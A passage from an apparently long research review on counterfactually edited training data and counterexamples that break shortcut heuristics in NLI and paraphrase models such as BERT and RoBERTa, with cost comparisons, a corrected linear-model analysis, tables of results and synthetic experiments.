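When edits cost as much as new questions, the clusters neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt. In a separate comparison with 3,700 questions, cluster size made no difference on two of three test sets. Once the cost ratio r fell to about 0.6, Khashabi and colleagues found that clusters had an advantage of 9% on questions that experts had edited and 4.5% on MultiRC, another reading dataset. But at that price the same budget also buys over 40% more questions, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of quantity than for the value of an edit.

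They also trained RoBERTa on each full dataset. The two are nearly the same size, with 9,727 training questions in the edited set and 9,427 in the original BoolQ. The model trained on the edited set scored higher on MultiRC (76.5% against 70.3%) but lower on ordinary BoolQ questions (78.6% against 86.1%). It also scored lower on the expert edits (69.3% against 71.1%), where one would most expect the edited training data to help. The MultiRC and expert tests have only 260 and 339 questions, so I would not read much into the 1.8-point gap on the expert edits.

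In practice, r may not be below 0.6. Khashabi and colleagues paid 20 cents per edited question and estimated r at 0.33, but they didn't know what BoolQ had cost, so they assumed 60 cents for a new question. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) timed professional annotators on NLI. In the standard procedure, annotators wrote three hypotheses from scratch for each premise. In one variant they edited copies of the premise instead, and in another they edited a similar sentence. Each procedure took three to four minutes per premise, so editing saved no noticeable time.

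Revising a finished pair until its label changes is a slightly different task from editing a copy of the premise, so the ratio for revisions may differ. If anything, it looks higher. Editing a single NLI sentence took about four minutes in Kaushik and colleagues' pilot studies, roughly as long as Bowman and colleagues' annotators needed to write three new hypotheses. Kaushik and colleagues also paid 65 cents per revision, while Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, put the full cost of an ordinary NLI pair at about 38 cents. The workers and instructions differed, but these figures give no sign that revising NLI pairs is cheaper than writing new ones.

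The edited text had fewer annotation artifacts. A model that saw only the hypotheses got 57.9% right on the standard data and 40.4% on the data from edited premises, and the strong link between "never" and contradiction disappeared. But training on the edited data was less useful for other language tasks. RoBERTa averaged 72.2 on a benchmark of eight such tasks after training on the standard data, 69.6 after training on edited premises and 67.3 without either. Bowman and colleagues suspect that starting from an empty text box encourages a kind of creativity that is worth the additional artifacts.

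Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, compared having crowdworkers write examples in the ordinary way with two procedures in which a program proposed the sentence pairs and people only labelled them. Given the same amount of annotator time, neither procedure produced better training data than writing did.

### When incomplete edits do harm

Low variety would explain why revisions are no better than new examples, but not why they are sometimes worse. Joshi and He offer an explanation. Suppose the premise describes a lady with her two children eating a pizza, and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis and the label from entailment to contradiction. The word "two" now occurs equally often under both labels, so it looks as irrelevant to the label as "lady". But the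 number matters too, since "three children" would also have contradicted the premise. A model trained on many edits like this one may learn to check the verb and ignore the number.

In their mathematical version, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The intended features x_r and the shortcut features x_s are Gaussian with means y·μ_r and y·μ_s, so both shift with the label. At test time, the shortcut features no longer do. The model is a linear regression with unlimited training data, so the results don't depend on sample size.

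To keep the numbers simple, let the variance around each centre be 1 and let μ_r and μ_s have length 1. The regression then behaves as follows:

- **Ordinary data:** The weights are μ_r/3 on the intended features and μ_s/3 on the shortcut features. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two kinds.
- **Complete edits:** Each revision moves all the intended features to the other side and leaves the shortcut features in place. Across originals and revisions, the shortcut features no longer predict the label. The weights become μ_r/2 and 0, which is the robust model.
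- **Incomplete edits:** Each revision moves only some of the intended features. The others stay in place while the label changes, just as the shortcut features do, so their weight also drops to 0.

Let a be the squared length of the part of μ_r that belongs to the edited features. Since μ_r has length 1, a is the share of the intended signal that the editors change. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and the robust model's output on test data. Their Proposition 1 is that incomplete edits give a larger error than no augmentation when a is below a threshold.

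For ordinary data, the weights differ from the robust ones by μ_r/6 and μ_s/3. These differences add 1/18 and 1/9 to the error, for a total of 1/6. For incomplete edits, the same calculation gives (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

| Share of the signal edited (a) | Error, ordinary data | Error, incomplete edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.300 |
| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.071 |
| 1.00 | 0.167 | 0.000 |

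The threshold is therefore 0.5. The paper gives about 0.767 because its proof contains a mistake. The proof gives an error of 1/2 + a/(1 + a) − a for incomplete edits, and the last term treats the edited and unedited intended features as uncorrelated. They are independent among examples with the same label but correlated across labels, as the first term correctly assumes. Accounting for this correlation changes the last term from a to 2a/(1 + a), which gives the error in the table. The proposition still holds with the lower threshold, and incomplete edits are less risky than the published figure implies. With three quarters of the signal edited, the published formula gives a slightly higher error than ordinary data, but the corrected error is less than half that of ordinary data.

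Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse nearly the same setting with a different classifier and measure how closely its weights align with the robust direction. With the same simple numbers, their formulas also give a crossing of one half. The crossing depends on the strength of the shortcut signal. If its squared strength is three times that of the intended signal, edits become worthwhile once they cover a quarter of the intended signal.

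Fan and colleagues use this to explain why revisions have done better on film reviews than on NLI. A review's verdict usually depends on a few evaluative words, so an editor who reverses the verdict has to change most of them. An NLI label can depend on the people, the action, the number or the place, and an editor may need to change only one of these to change the label.

### Testing one type of edit at a time

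Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' NLI revisions into six types. Lexical edits replace a few words without changing their parts of speech ("swimming" becomes "running"), and "resemantic" edits replace a short phrase. The other four types only insert words, only delete words, change a quantity, or change a negation. For each of the three most common types, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 seeds and their 700 revisions, then tested it on all six types. The baseline model was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

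| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insert edits | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions gave the best score on insertions and the worst on negation, where it scored 14 points lower than training on ordinary data. It helped with deletions, which are insertions in reverse. Training on resemantic edits hurt performance less, probably because the category is broad enough to include many of the others.

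Much of this pattern depends on which pairs happened to be in the training sets. In an appendix, Joshi and He repeat the experiment with five different samples. Models trained on lexical or resemantic edits then scored higher than models trained on ordinary pairs on all five of the other edit types. On insertions, for example, lexical edits led to a score of 74.0%, against 71.4% for ordinary pairs. Only training on insertions still did harm. It led to a score of 57.8% on negation, against 66.8% for ordinary pairs, though that test set has just 80 examples. So training on one type of edit can make a model worse at others, but it usually doesn't.

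The harm also seems to occur only when edits make up a large share of the training data. When Joshi and He trained on 7,000 NLI examples, 10% of them revisions, insertions no longer lowered accuracy on negation (77.3% with and without them). On BoolQ, where edits made up 683 of 9,427 training questions, lexical edits raised accuracy on quantity edits from 61.0% to 70.8%. Only training on negation edits lowered any score, by two or three points on two of the other types.

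The linear model predicts something like this. Revisions fully cancel the signal of the unedited features only when they make up half of the data. At 10%, those features still indicate the right label in 90% of the examples and the wrong one in the rest, so they keep 80% of their original correlation with the label. The shortcut features do too, so a small share of untargeted revisions does little damage but also does little to break a heuristic.

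### More types of edit and more data

If narrow editing is the problem, a wider range of edits should help. Joshi and He started with insertions and added one type of edit at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types, and with all of them it exceeded the accuracy from ordinary SNLI pairs. However, insertions were the one type that reliably did harm, so part of the rise may come from having fewer of them.

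Collecting more revisions from the same kind of worker didn't have this effect. On MNLI, revised data outperformed ordinary data only up to about 2,000 examples, then fell behind. On BoolQ, the two were about level at 1,000 examples, and further edits made performance on MultiRC worse. Joshi and He suggest that workers keep making the same kinds of change, whereas every ordinary example can add something new.

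Better pretraining also reduced the benefit. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on revised data and 59.7% after training on ordinary data, a difference within the noise. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with revised data and 73.8% with ordinary data. It probably learned from ordinary pairs much of what it could have learned from revised ones.

Fan and colleagues disagree. In their own size-matched comparison, revised data did better than original data on both sentiment and NLI, except with an unpretrained network on NLI. Their RoBERTa got 71.0% on MNLI with revised data, close to Joshi and He's figure, so the dispute must be mainly about how well models trained on ordinary data perform. The results may differ because Fan and colleagues chose which version of each model to test by its performance on the training data, whereas Huang and colleagues used held-out data and searched over settings.

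They also found a drawback of word-level editing in the film reviews. Their model trained on revised data tended to misclassify sentences with a complicated structure. One review calls a film predictable, then praises its style "and even some depth". A model trained on original reviews gave this a 99% probability of being positive, while the one trained on revised data rated it slightly more likely to be negative. Editors mostly swap evaluative words, so training on the revisions does little to teach a model to attend to "but".

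Language models can now make the edits more cheaply, but not necessarily better. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) had three open models edit NLI pairs so that a classifier would change its prediction. In English, only 43% to 51% of the edits succeeded, and adding them to the training data had mixed results. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) does not require edits to be minimal. It breaks a text into short statements, changes those that determine the label, shuffles or drops some of the others, and has a language model write a new text from them. The new text keeps the suspected shortcut words under a different label, so it can still serve as a counterexample, but its wording is much less tied to the original. CoBA beat methods based on minimal edits in most comparisons on NLI and sentiment. It also uses a new method to pick which words to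 change, so the improvement may not come entirely from variety, but the result suggests that training data can have both variety and counterexamples.

### Heuristics that the revisions strengthen

Kaushik and colleagues' method balances the words that editors leave alone but not the words they add, which reflect the editors' own habits. Joshi and He found that most seed hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were already contradictions, and that the proportion rose when the revisions were included. The share of entailments also rose among pairs in which over 90% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise.

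An editor who needs a contradiction can add "not", and one who needs an entailment can bring the hypothesis closer to the premise. Both edits are small and the resulting examples are correctly labelled, but each edit supports a heuristic.

The effect on negation shows up in the models' accuracy. On Naik and colleagues' negation test, RoBERTa scored 49.6% when trained on revised data and 57.5% when trained on ordinary data. On real MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, it scored 55.7% and 63.3% respectively. These scores confirm the result Huang and colleagues got on the negation test and make their guess about its cause more likely. For overlap, Joshi and He could not see a difference in accuracy, because both models got less than 10% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right.

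### Edits aimed at a known heuristic

One reply is that nobody had asked these editors to break a heuristic, and few of them would have thought to keep every word of the premise while making the hypothesis false. Min and colleagues' script did that. Its 1,215 inverted pairs raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs from 28% to 73%, while several thousand crowdsourced revisions left Huang and colleagues' RoBERTa below 3%. The starting points are too different for a direct comparison, but only the targeted pairs are known to have changed the score. Huang and colleagues propose having experts direct the editing towards particular heuristics.

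Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used a language model to counter two-word phrases that give away the label in SNLI, such as "nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions. The language model rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged. Each phrase then occurred equally often with and without its usual label. After further training on 14,631 such revisions, their seeds and an equal number of ordinary pairs, a small model got both versions of a test pair right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on SNLI fell slightly, from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the test pairs came from the same procedure and targeted the same sort of phrase, so they don't show whether the model improved at anything else.

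Parrish and colleagues did look for wider gains, though their workers wrote new hypotheses instead of editing old ones. Over five weekly rounds, linguists studied the incoming data, banned the words most closely associated with each label and offered small bonuses for meeting challenges, such as using only content words from the premise or using none of them. A control group wrote without these constraints.

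The guided data contained weaker hypothesis cues. In the last two rounds, it also led to higher accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs for the overlap and subsequence heuristics, but the difference was statistically significant only for a model already trained on MNLI. It did not improve accuracy on MNLI itself or on Adversarial NLI, a dataset people wrote to fool models. With the linguists' time included, each guided example cost 31% more than an ordinary one. That may be a fair price for fixing a known heuristic, but for general accuracy the money would have been better spent on more ordinary examples.

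## How many counterexamples are enough

McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on HANS-like examples but did not determine how many counterexamples it takes to stop a model from relying on a heuristic. Published answers range from about 20 to several thousand, but they are hard to compare because "how many" can mean the number of counterexamples, their share of the training data, or how often they appear during training.

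### Count, share and visits

Counterexamples can be a small share of the training data, as in Min and colleagues' inversion sets. The medium set's 405 pairs, added to about 297,000 from MNLI, make up 0.14% of the training data, or one example in 734. If BERT is trained on batches of 32 examples, a common size, one of the added pairs would appear about once every 23 batches. The table gives these figures for all three sets.

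| Pairs added | Share of training data | Average gap between added pairs, in batches of 32 | Visits in three passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 101 | 0.03% | 92 | 303 |
| 405 | 0.14% | 23 | 1,215 |
| 1,215 | 0.41% | 8 | 3,645 |

A researcher can change one of these quantities without changing all of them. Training for more passes adds visits but doesn't change the count or share. Copying each counterexample three times raises the share and the visits but adds no new sentences. Deleting ordinary examples raises only the share. In the inversion experiment, all three quantities rose together, so the results can't show which one mattered.

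The share of counterexamples also depends on the denominator. McCoy and colleagues found 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, which is 0.07% of the training set but 11% of the 2,419 pairs to which the heuristic applies. Adding 405 counterexamples would raise the 11% to about 24%.

Counterexamples that make up only one in 734 training examples can affect a model partly because training doesn't weight all examples equally in practice. With the usual loss function, an example's push on the model's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose p is 0.99 for ordinary examples and 0.05 for counterexamples. The 297,000 ordinary examples then exert a total push of 2,970 and the 405 counterexamples one of 385, which is 11% of the combined total. Real examples vary much more than this, but the calculation shows why a tiny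 share of counterexamples can have a large effect once the model has fitted most of the data.

Even when counterexamples strongly influence training, the model may not learn the right thing from them. If there are only a few, it can memorize each one, and repeating them makes this easier. With more distinct examples, a general rule becomes a simpler solution than memorization.

### The counterexamples already in MNLI

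Some counterexamples are already in the training data. Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models do better on challenge sets than models trained from scratch because they generalize better from these rare examples, not because they can handle patterns that the training data lacks. In their experiments, BERT scored 62.5% on HANS overall, while the same network without pretraining scored 49.9%, which is chance.

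Their count of 727 full-overlap non-entailments in MNLI probably differs from McCoy and colleagues' 261 because the two teams matched words differently. A third count supports this explanation. Rajaee and colleagues found 782 such pairs in a subset of only 66,000 MNLI examples, which would be impossible under the rule that gave 727 for the full set.

Tu and colleagues report that 85% of their 727 pairs, or about 618, fall under lexical overlap and not the narrower heuristics, compared with 189 for McCoy and colleagues. The counts are much closer for pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, at about 109 and 72. This pattern could arise if Tu and colleagues let a hypothesis use a word more often than the premise does, which would admit more rearranged sentences but no additional unbroken runs.

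To test whether the existing counterexamples matter, Tu and colleagues sorted MNLI's non-entailment pairs by overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, but it didn't when they removed the same number of random examples. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data by overlap, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, although RoBERTa-large did slightly better.

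This is good evidence that high-overlap non-entailments matter, but not that the 727 pairs alone explain the result. The removed pairs made up 6.4% of MNLI, or about 25,000 pairs, so nearly all of them had at least one hypothesis word missing from the premise. Models apparently learn something about full overlap from pairs with nearly full overlap. The number of counterexamples in MNLI therefore depends on how much overlap the definition requires, and could be anywhere from a few hundred to many thousands.

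Rajaee and colleagues' results seem to contradict this one, but their models had already trained on the whole of MNLI before they were trained further on 66,000 hard examples. Leaving the 782 full-overlap pairs out of the further training lowered BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS by only about six points. Leaving out all 6,350 non-entailments with at least 80% overlap lowered it by no more than that, although RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. Since the models had seen all of these pairs in their first round of training, the experiment shows only that they didn't need to see them again.

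The same counterexamples are enough for some models but not others. *Generalization in NLI* compares several sizes of BERT and RoBERTa trained on the same MNLI data, and therefore the same counterexamples. The versions of BERT with up to 42 million parameters scored between 50% and 52% on HANS. BERT-large, with 340 million, reached 72%, and RoBERTa-large reached 80%. Size isn't the only factor, since ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, scored 67% with 11 million.

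How many counterexamples are enough also depends on the test. Joshi and colleagues tested models on non-entailed examples from MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. Accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 56.2% on the non-entailed half of HANS. MNLI seems to have enough counterexamples of the kinds it contains, but it has few passives or sentences that begin with "probably", both of which HANS tests heavily.

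### Rare examples take longer to learn

Tu and colleagues also studied the effect of repeated passes over the training data. They trained BERT on MNLI for 20 passes and separately tracked the non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap. Average accuracy on held-out data stopped rising after about five passes, but accuracy on these pairs kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 passes to approach zero.

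A researcher who stops training when in-distribution accuracy levels off will stop too early for the model to learn from the counterexamples. Accuracy on the usual development set won't reveal the problem. If 0.07% of its 9,815 pairs contradict the heuristic, as in the training set, that is about seven pairs, and getting them all right would hardly change the score.

The benefit of longer training is less certain. When Rajaee and colleagues trained for 20 passes, BERT's score on HANS rose only from 63.9% to 65.8%, and RoBERTa's didn't improve. After three passes, their BERT was already above Tu and colleagues' final 62.5%, so it may have had less left to gain. Bandel and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since the extra passes may simply have made BERT less likely to answer "entailment".

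### PAWS and a harder kind of counterexample

Models can learn some kinds of counterexample much faster than others. The clearest comparison is between HANS and PAWS, the challenge set for Quora Question Pairs (QQP). QQP has about 364,000 training pairs, but Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) point out in *PAWS* that it has only about 1,000 pairs whose two questions use exactly the same words, and about 80% of these are paraphrases. A model can therefore learn that questions with the same words have the same meaning, and treat "flights from New York to Florida" as a paraphrase of "flights from Florida to New York".

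To produce counterexamples, the researchers first labelled each word or name in a sentence by type, such as adjective or location. A program then put the sentence's own words back into slots of the matching type, and a language model picked the most natural new order. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" The researchers kept a new sentence only if the language model gave it a probability almost as high as the original's. People corrected or rejected awkward sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, with at least four required to agree.

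One set built from Quora questions has 12,665 pairs, 31% of them paraphrases. A larger set from Wikipedia also used back translation, in which a program translates a sentence into German and back to get a paraphrase with different wording or word order.

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP, with and without 11,988 of the new Quora pairs, and tested them on the other 677.

| Model | PAWS accuracy, QQP only | PAWS accuracy, QQP and PAWS |
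| --- | --- | --- |
| Bag of words | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| Decomposable Attention | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 33.5 | 85.0 |

BERT's accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs stayed at 90.5%. The bag-of-words model learned almost nothing, and no number of examples would have helped it much, because its only features are single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

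These scores have a different baseline from those on HANS. If about 31% of the test pairs are paraphrases, as in the whole set, a model that always answers "paraphrase" scores about 31%, and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores about 69%. Some of the improvement could come from answering "paraphrase" less often. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids this problem because it depends on how well a model ranks the pairs, not on its threshold for answering "paraphrase". BERT's score on this measure rose from 35% to 83%, so most of the gain is real.

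The gain needed thousands of pairs. BERT and DIIN both reached about 74% on this measure with 6,000 pairs, and both were still improving when the full set ran out. DIIN scored 78% on the Quora test pairs after training on the 11,988 Quora pairs, but only 59% after training on a larger set of 49,401 pairs from Wikipedia.

Tu and colleagues compared HANS and PAWS by fine-tuning models on 11,990 examples from each. Every model quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and reached only around 90% with the full set. To explain the difference, they point to sentence complexity: sentences average 20.7 words in PAWS and 9.2 in HANS. Within PAWS, accuracy was also lower on longer sentences and on those with deeper parse trees.

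The variety of sentence structures probably matters as well. The HANS training and test examples come from the same 30 templates, so after a few hundred examples a model has seen every structure in the test. PAWS has no fixed set of structures. How quickly models learn HANS is therefore a poor guide to how many counterexamples it would take to break a heuristic in ordinary text.

### How other tasks make a few counterexamples go further

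QQP has very few counterexamples. Tu and colleagues count 247 non-paraphrase pairs with identical words, and BERT trained on QQP alone scored 36.1% on PAWS. To make better use of these pairs, they trained a shared pretrained model on several datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each. They added MNLI, SNLI and HANS when training for QQP, and SNLI, QQP and PAWS when training for MNLI.

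BERT's accuracy rose from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS and from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS. RoBERTa-base rose from 42.6% to 51.7% on PAWS but didn't improve on HANS, perhaps because it already used MNLI's counterexamples well. In-distribution accuracy changed by a point or less.

The counterexamples in HANS seem to have caused little of the improvement on PAWS. Leaving HANS out of the mix lowered the PAWS score by only 0.6 points, whereas leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. Tu and colleagues then removed counterexamples from one dataset at a time, and removed the same number of random examples as a control.

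| Removed before training on all the datasets | BERT's accuracy on PAWS |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 45.9 |
| 228 random QQP pairs | 44.3 |
| 228 QQP counterexamples | 38.2 |
| 727 random MNLI pairs | 45.0 |
| 727 MNLI counterexamples | 44.3 |

Without those 228 pairs, which are 0.06% of QQP, training on several tasks was only about two points better than training on QQP alone. The other datasets seem to help mainly by improving what BERT learns from QQP's own counterexamples. Removing these pairs is a cleaner test than the MNLI removal experiment, because it took out only pairs with complete overlap and still had a clear effect. But a few hundred pairs are far from solving the problem, since 45.9% is well below what a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

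### Twenty examples, whatever their share

The lowest figure comes from a short abstract, apparently from an early stage of Jha and colleagues' work on toy tasks. In its synthetic data, models switched from the heuristic to the general rule after about 20 counterexamples, whether those were half of the relevant examples or only 1% (20 against nearly 2,000 supporting examples). If this holds in general, the effect depends on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the relevant examples.

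The abstract also reports that adding about 20 examples for each of 30 templates sharply improved BERT trained on MNLI. These roughly 600 examples are 0.15% of the training data, close to the share of Min and colleagues' medium set. If the templates are the 30 in HANS, half of them support the heuristics, so only about 300 of the examples are counterexamples.

A constant count is plausible because, as explained earlier, ordinary examples have little effect on further training once a model has fitted them, so it may not matter much how many there are. But 20 can't be a general threshold. Min and colleagues added 101 swapped sentences, and BERT still got only 53% of the subject-object swaps in HANS right. With 405, it got all of them right. Their sentences came from MNLI, while the 20 examples per template presumably looked just like the test examples. Jha and colleagues' later experiments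 also varied how easily a model can detect the intended feature, the next step named in the abstract.

### One hundred runs of the same experiment

Any threshold also has to be distinguishable from the variation between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* describes the 100 runs that Min and colleagues used as their baseline. The runs used the same pretrained weights and data, and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. The table gives the results, in percent, on MNLI and on some of the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS.

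| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 | under 1 |
| All non-entailed overlap pairs | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| Subject-object swap | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 | 18 |
| Passive | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

On average, a pair of these models gave the same label to 93% of the MNLI examples. Yet one model got none of the subject-object swaps right and another got two thirds right, both without added counterexamples.

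Scores vary so much between runs that a threshold based on one run per set size is close to meaningless. If the scores follow a bell curve, two runs on identical data will typically differ by about 14 points on the non-entailed overlap pairs, and about one unaugmented run in 15 will score above 46%, the average that Min and colleagues got with 101 added examples. Someone who trained one model on MNLI alone and another with 101 counterexamples added could easily conclude that the additions did nothing, or that they solved half the problem.

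Min and colleagues averaged 15 runs for each size of this set, which reduces the uncertainty in each average to about three points if augmented runs vary as much as unaugmented ones. With that uncertainty, the rise from 28% to 46% is clearly real, and so is the rise to 71% with 405 examples. The difference between 71% and the 73% reached with 1,215 examples could be due to chance. The perfect score on swaps is the most certain result, because no unaugmented run came close to it.

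But the 15 runs all used the same 101 pairs. Min and colleagues drew each set only once, so their averages don't show how much the results depend on which examples it contained. The choice of examples probably matters most for the smallest set, where a few wrong labels or odd sentences make up a larger share.

The runs may also fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that did well on the overlap pairs and those that did badly lie in separate basins, which are regions of possible weights where one can move from one model to another without passing through much worse ones. If so, adding counterexamples may work partly by making a run more likely to end up in the better basin. An average of 46% could then come from a mixture of good and bad runs, and it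 would make more sense to ask how many examples give a 90% chance of a good run.

Differences in training code can matter as much as the seed. *Generalization in NLI* reports that BERT scored 54% on HANS with one training program and 69% with another, using the same model and data. The second figure is an average of 16 runs, so luck doesn't explain the gap. This 15-point difference is larger than the overall HANS improvement from any of the inversion sets.

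### The set sizes side by side

The table lists the main results by number of counterexamples. The shares cover only the counterexamples, not supporting examples added with them.

| Source | Counterexamples | Share of training data | Model | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 challenge examples, in a separate final stage | all of that stage | ESIM | over 90% of the gap closes on the negation stress test |
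| Min and colleagues | 101 added | 0.03% | BERT | 28% → 46% on non-entailed overlap pairs |
| Tu and colleagues | 247 already in QQP | 0.07% | BERT | 36% on PAWS |
| Short abstract on toy tasks | 300 to 600 added | 0.08% to 0.15% | BERT | sharp rise in generalization |
| Min and colleagues | 405 added | 0.14% | BERT | 28% → 71% on non-entailed overlap pairs |
| Tu and colleagues | 727 already in MNLI | 0.19% | BERT | 62.5% on all of HANS |
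| Min and colleagues | 1,215 added | 0.41% | BERT | 28% → 73% on non-entailed overlap pairs |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 8,200 added | 2.2% | BERT | 33.5% → 85% on PAWS |
| McCoy and colleagues | 15,000 added | 3.5% | BERT | 100% on all of HANS |

A few hundred added examples can clearly change how BERT handles a simple, regular pattern. The rows for 405 and 727 also show that counterexamples aren't interchangeable. The 405 inversions that Min and colleagues added all counter the heuristic in the same way, while the hundreds of counterexamples already in MNLI are varied, and many can be classified using a different shortcut, such as a negation found only in the premise.

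The table doesn't show how many counterexamples would be enough to break a new heuristic, because the tests differ in difficulty and only some of the added examples came from the same templates as the test. It also doesn't show whether the effect depends on the number of counterexamples or on their share of the data. MNLI and QQP are nearly the same size, so 400 examples are about 0.1% of either dataset, and a larger number always means a larger share.

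A fairly simple experiment would show whether the share of counterexamples in the training data matters as well as their count. It would add the same 405 inversions to 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 ordinary pairs, with several draws of the 405 and at least ten runs of each. The number of passes should stay the same so that the model sees each inversion equally often. If accuracy on HANS is the same at all three sizes, the count is what matters. If accuracy falls as the ordinary data grows, the share matters too, and someone with a larger training set will need more counterexamples.

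## Whether the model learns the intended rule or only drops the heuristic

If BERT stops labeling every pair of sentences with matching words "entailment", it may have begun to use who did what to whom, or it may have learned only that matching words are no reason to choose that label. Either change raises accuracy on shortcut-only counterexamples, the score that most of the experiments so far rely on, so telling the two apart takes other kinds of test example.

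### Four groups of test examples

The table uses a hypothetical task with two answers, where "yes" is correct whenever the intended feature is present. Examples fall into four groups, depending on whether they have the shortcut feature, the intended feature, both or neither. The table shows the percentage accuracy a model would get on each group by following a given rule, with the group's correct answer in brackets.

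| Rule | Shortcut only (no) | Intended only (yes) | Both (yes) | Neither (no) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes if the shortcut is present (the heuristic) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always no | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always yes | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Guess if the shortcut is present, otherwise no | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Yes only if both features are present | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Yes if the intended feature is present | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

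A model that always answers "no" does as well on shortcut-only examples as one that has learned the task. The entailed pairs in HANS, which belong to the "both" group, reveal the difference. But HANS can't detect a model that answers "yes" only when both features are present. That model would score 100% on all of HANS and reject every entailment expressed in new words. More shortcut-only counterexamples wouldn't correct it, since it already gets them right. Rajaee and colleagues measured BERT's trouble with low-overlap entailments in SNLI, which looks like a milder form of this error.

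### Number sequences with a known rule

Real sentences seldom allow a clean separation of the two features, so Jha and colleagues used sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut feature was the presence of the number 2. They set up four versions of the task, each with its own intended feature:

- the number 1 occurs somewhere in the sequence
- the sequence begins with the same number twice
- the first and last numbers are the same
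- two neighbouring numbers are the same, anywhere in the sequence

The first is by far the easiest for the network and the last is the hardest. Every training set started with 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither, so the rule "yes if there is a 2" was always right for these. Jha and colleagues then added between 0 and 100,000 shortcut-only examples and between 0 and 100,000 intended-only ones, in ten steps each and in every combination. They did about three runs per combination, for a total of 1,191 models. The test sequences used different numbers from the training ones, so memorizing particular pairs of numbers didn't help.

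They summarized the results with a regression that estimates how accuracy on each group changes with the number of examples of each kind. It controls for training set size and label balance, since added examples change both. The counts are log-transformed and standardized, so the coefficients are best compared with one another.

| Examples added | Shortcut only | Intended only | Both | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
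| Shortcut-only counterexamples | 0.37 | 0.03 | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| Intended-only counterexamples | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.28 | −0.72 |

Shortcut-only examples improved accuracy on shortcut-only test cases, lowered it when both features were present, and had no detectable effect on intended-only cases (0.03, the only coefficient in the table that is not statistically significant). This is what happens when a model simply answers "no" more often after seeing the shortcut. Min and colleagues' inversion set also lowered accuracy on entailed overlap pairs.

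The 0.03 is an average over four very different tasks. In a second regression with separate estimates for each feature, shortcut-only examples helped somewhat on intended-only cases for the two features of middling difficulty (0.19 and 0.16), but not for the hardest feature (−0.05). There was little left to gain for the easiest feature, the presence of a 1, because the network already based its answers on it with only one shortcut-only example for every 10,000 sequences that had both features.

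### Swapping one shortcut rule for another

Straight-line coefficients don't show that accuracy changed in two phases, which Jha and colleagues saw most clearly when they added intended-only examples. Up to about 2,000 of these, or 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on intended-only cases and fell or stayed flat on cases with neither feature. The network had begun to follow a different rule about the shortcut, answering "yes" to sequences without a 2 whether or not they had the intended feature.

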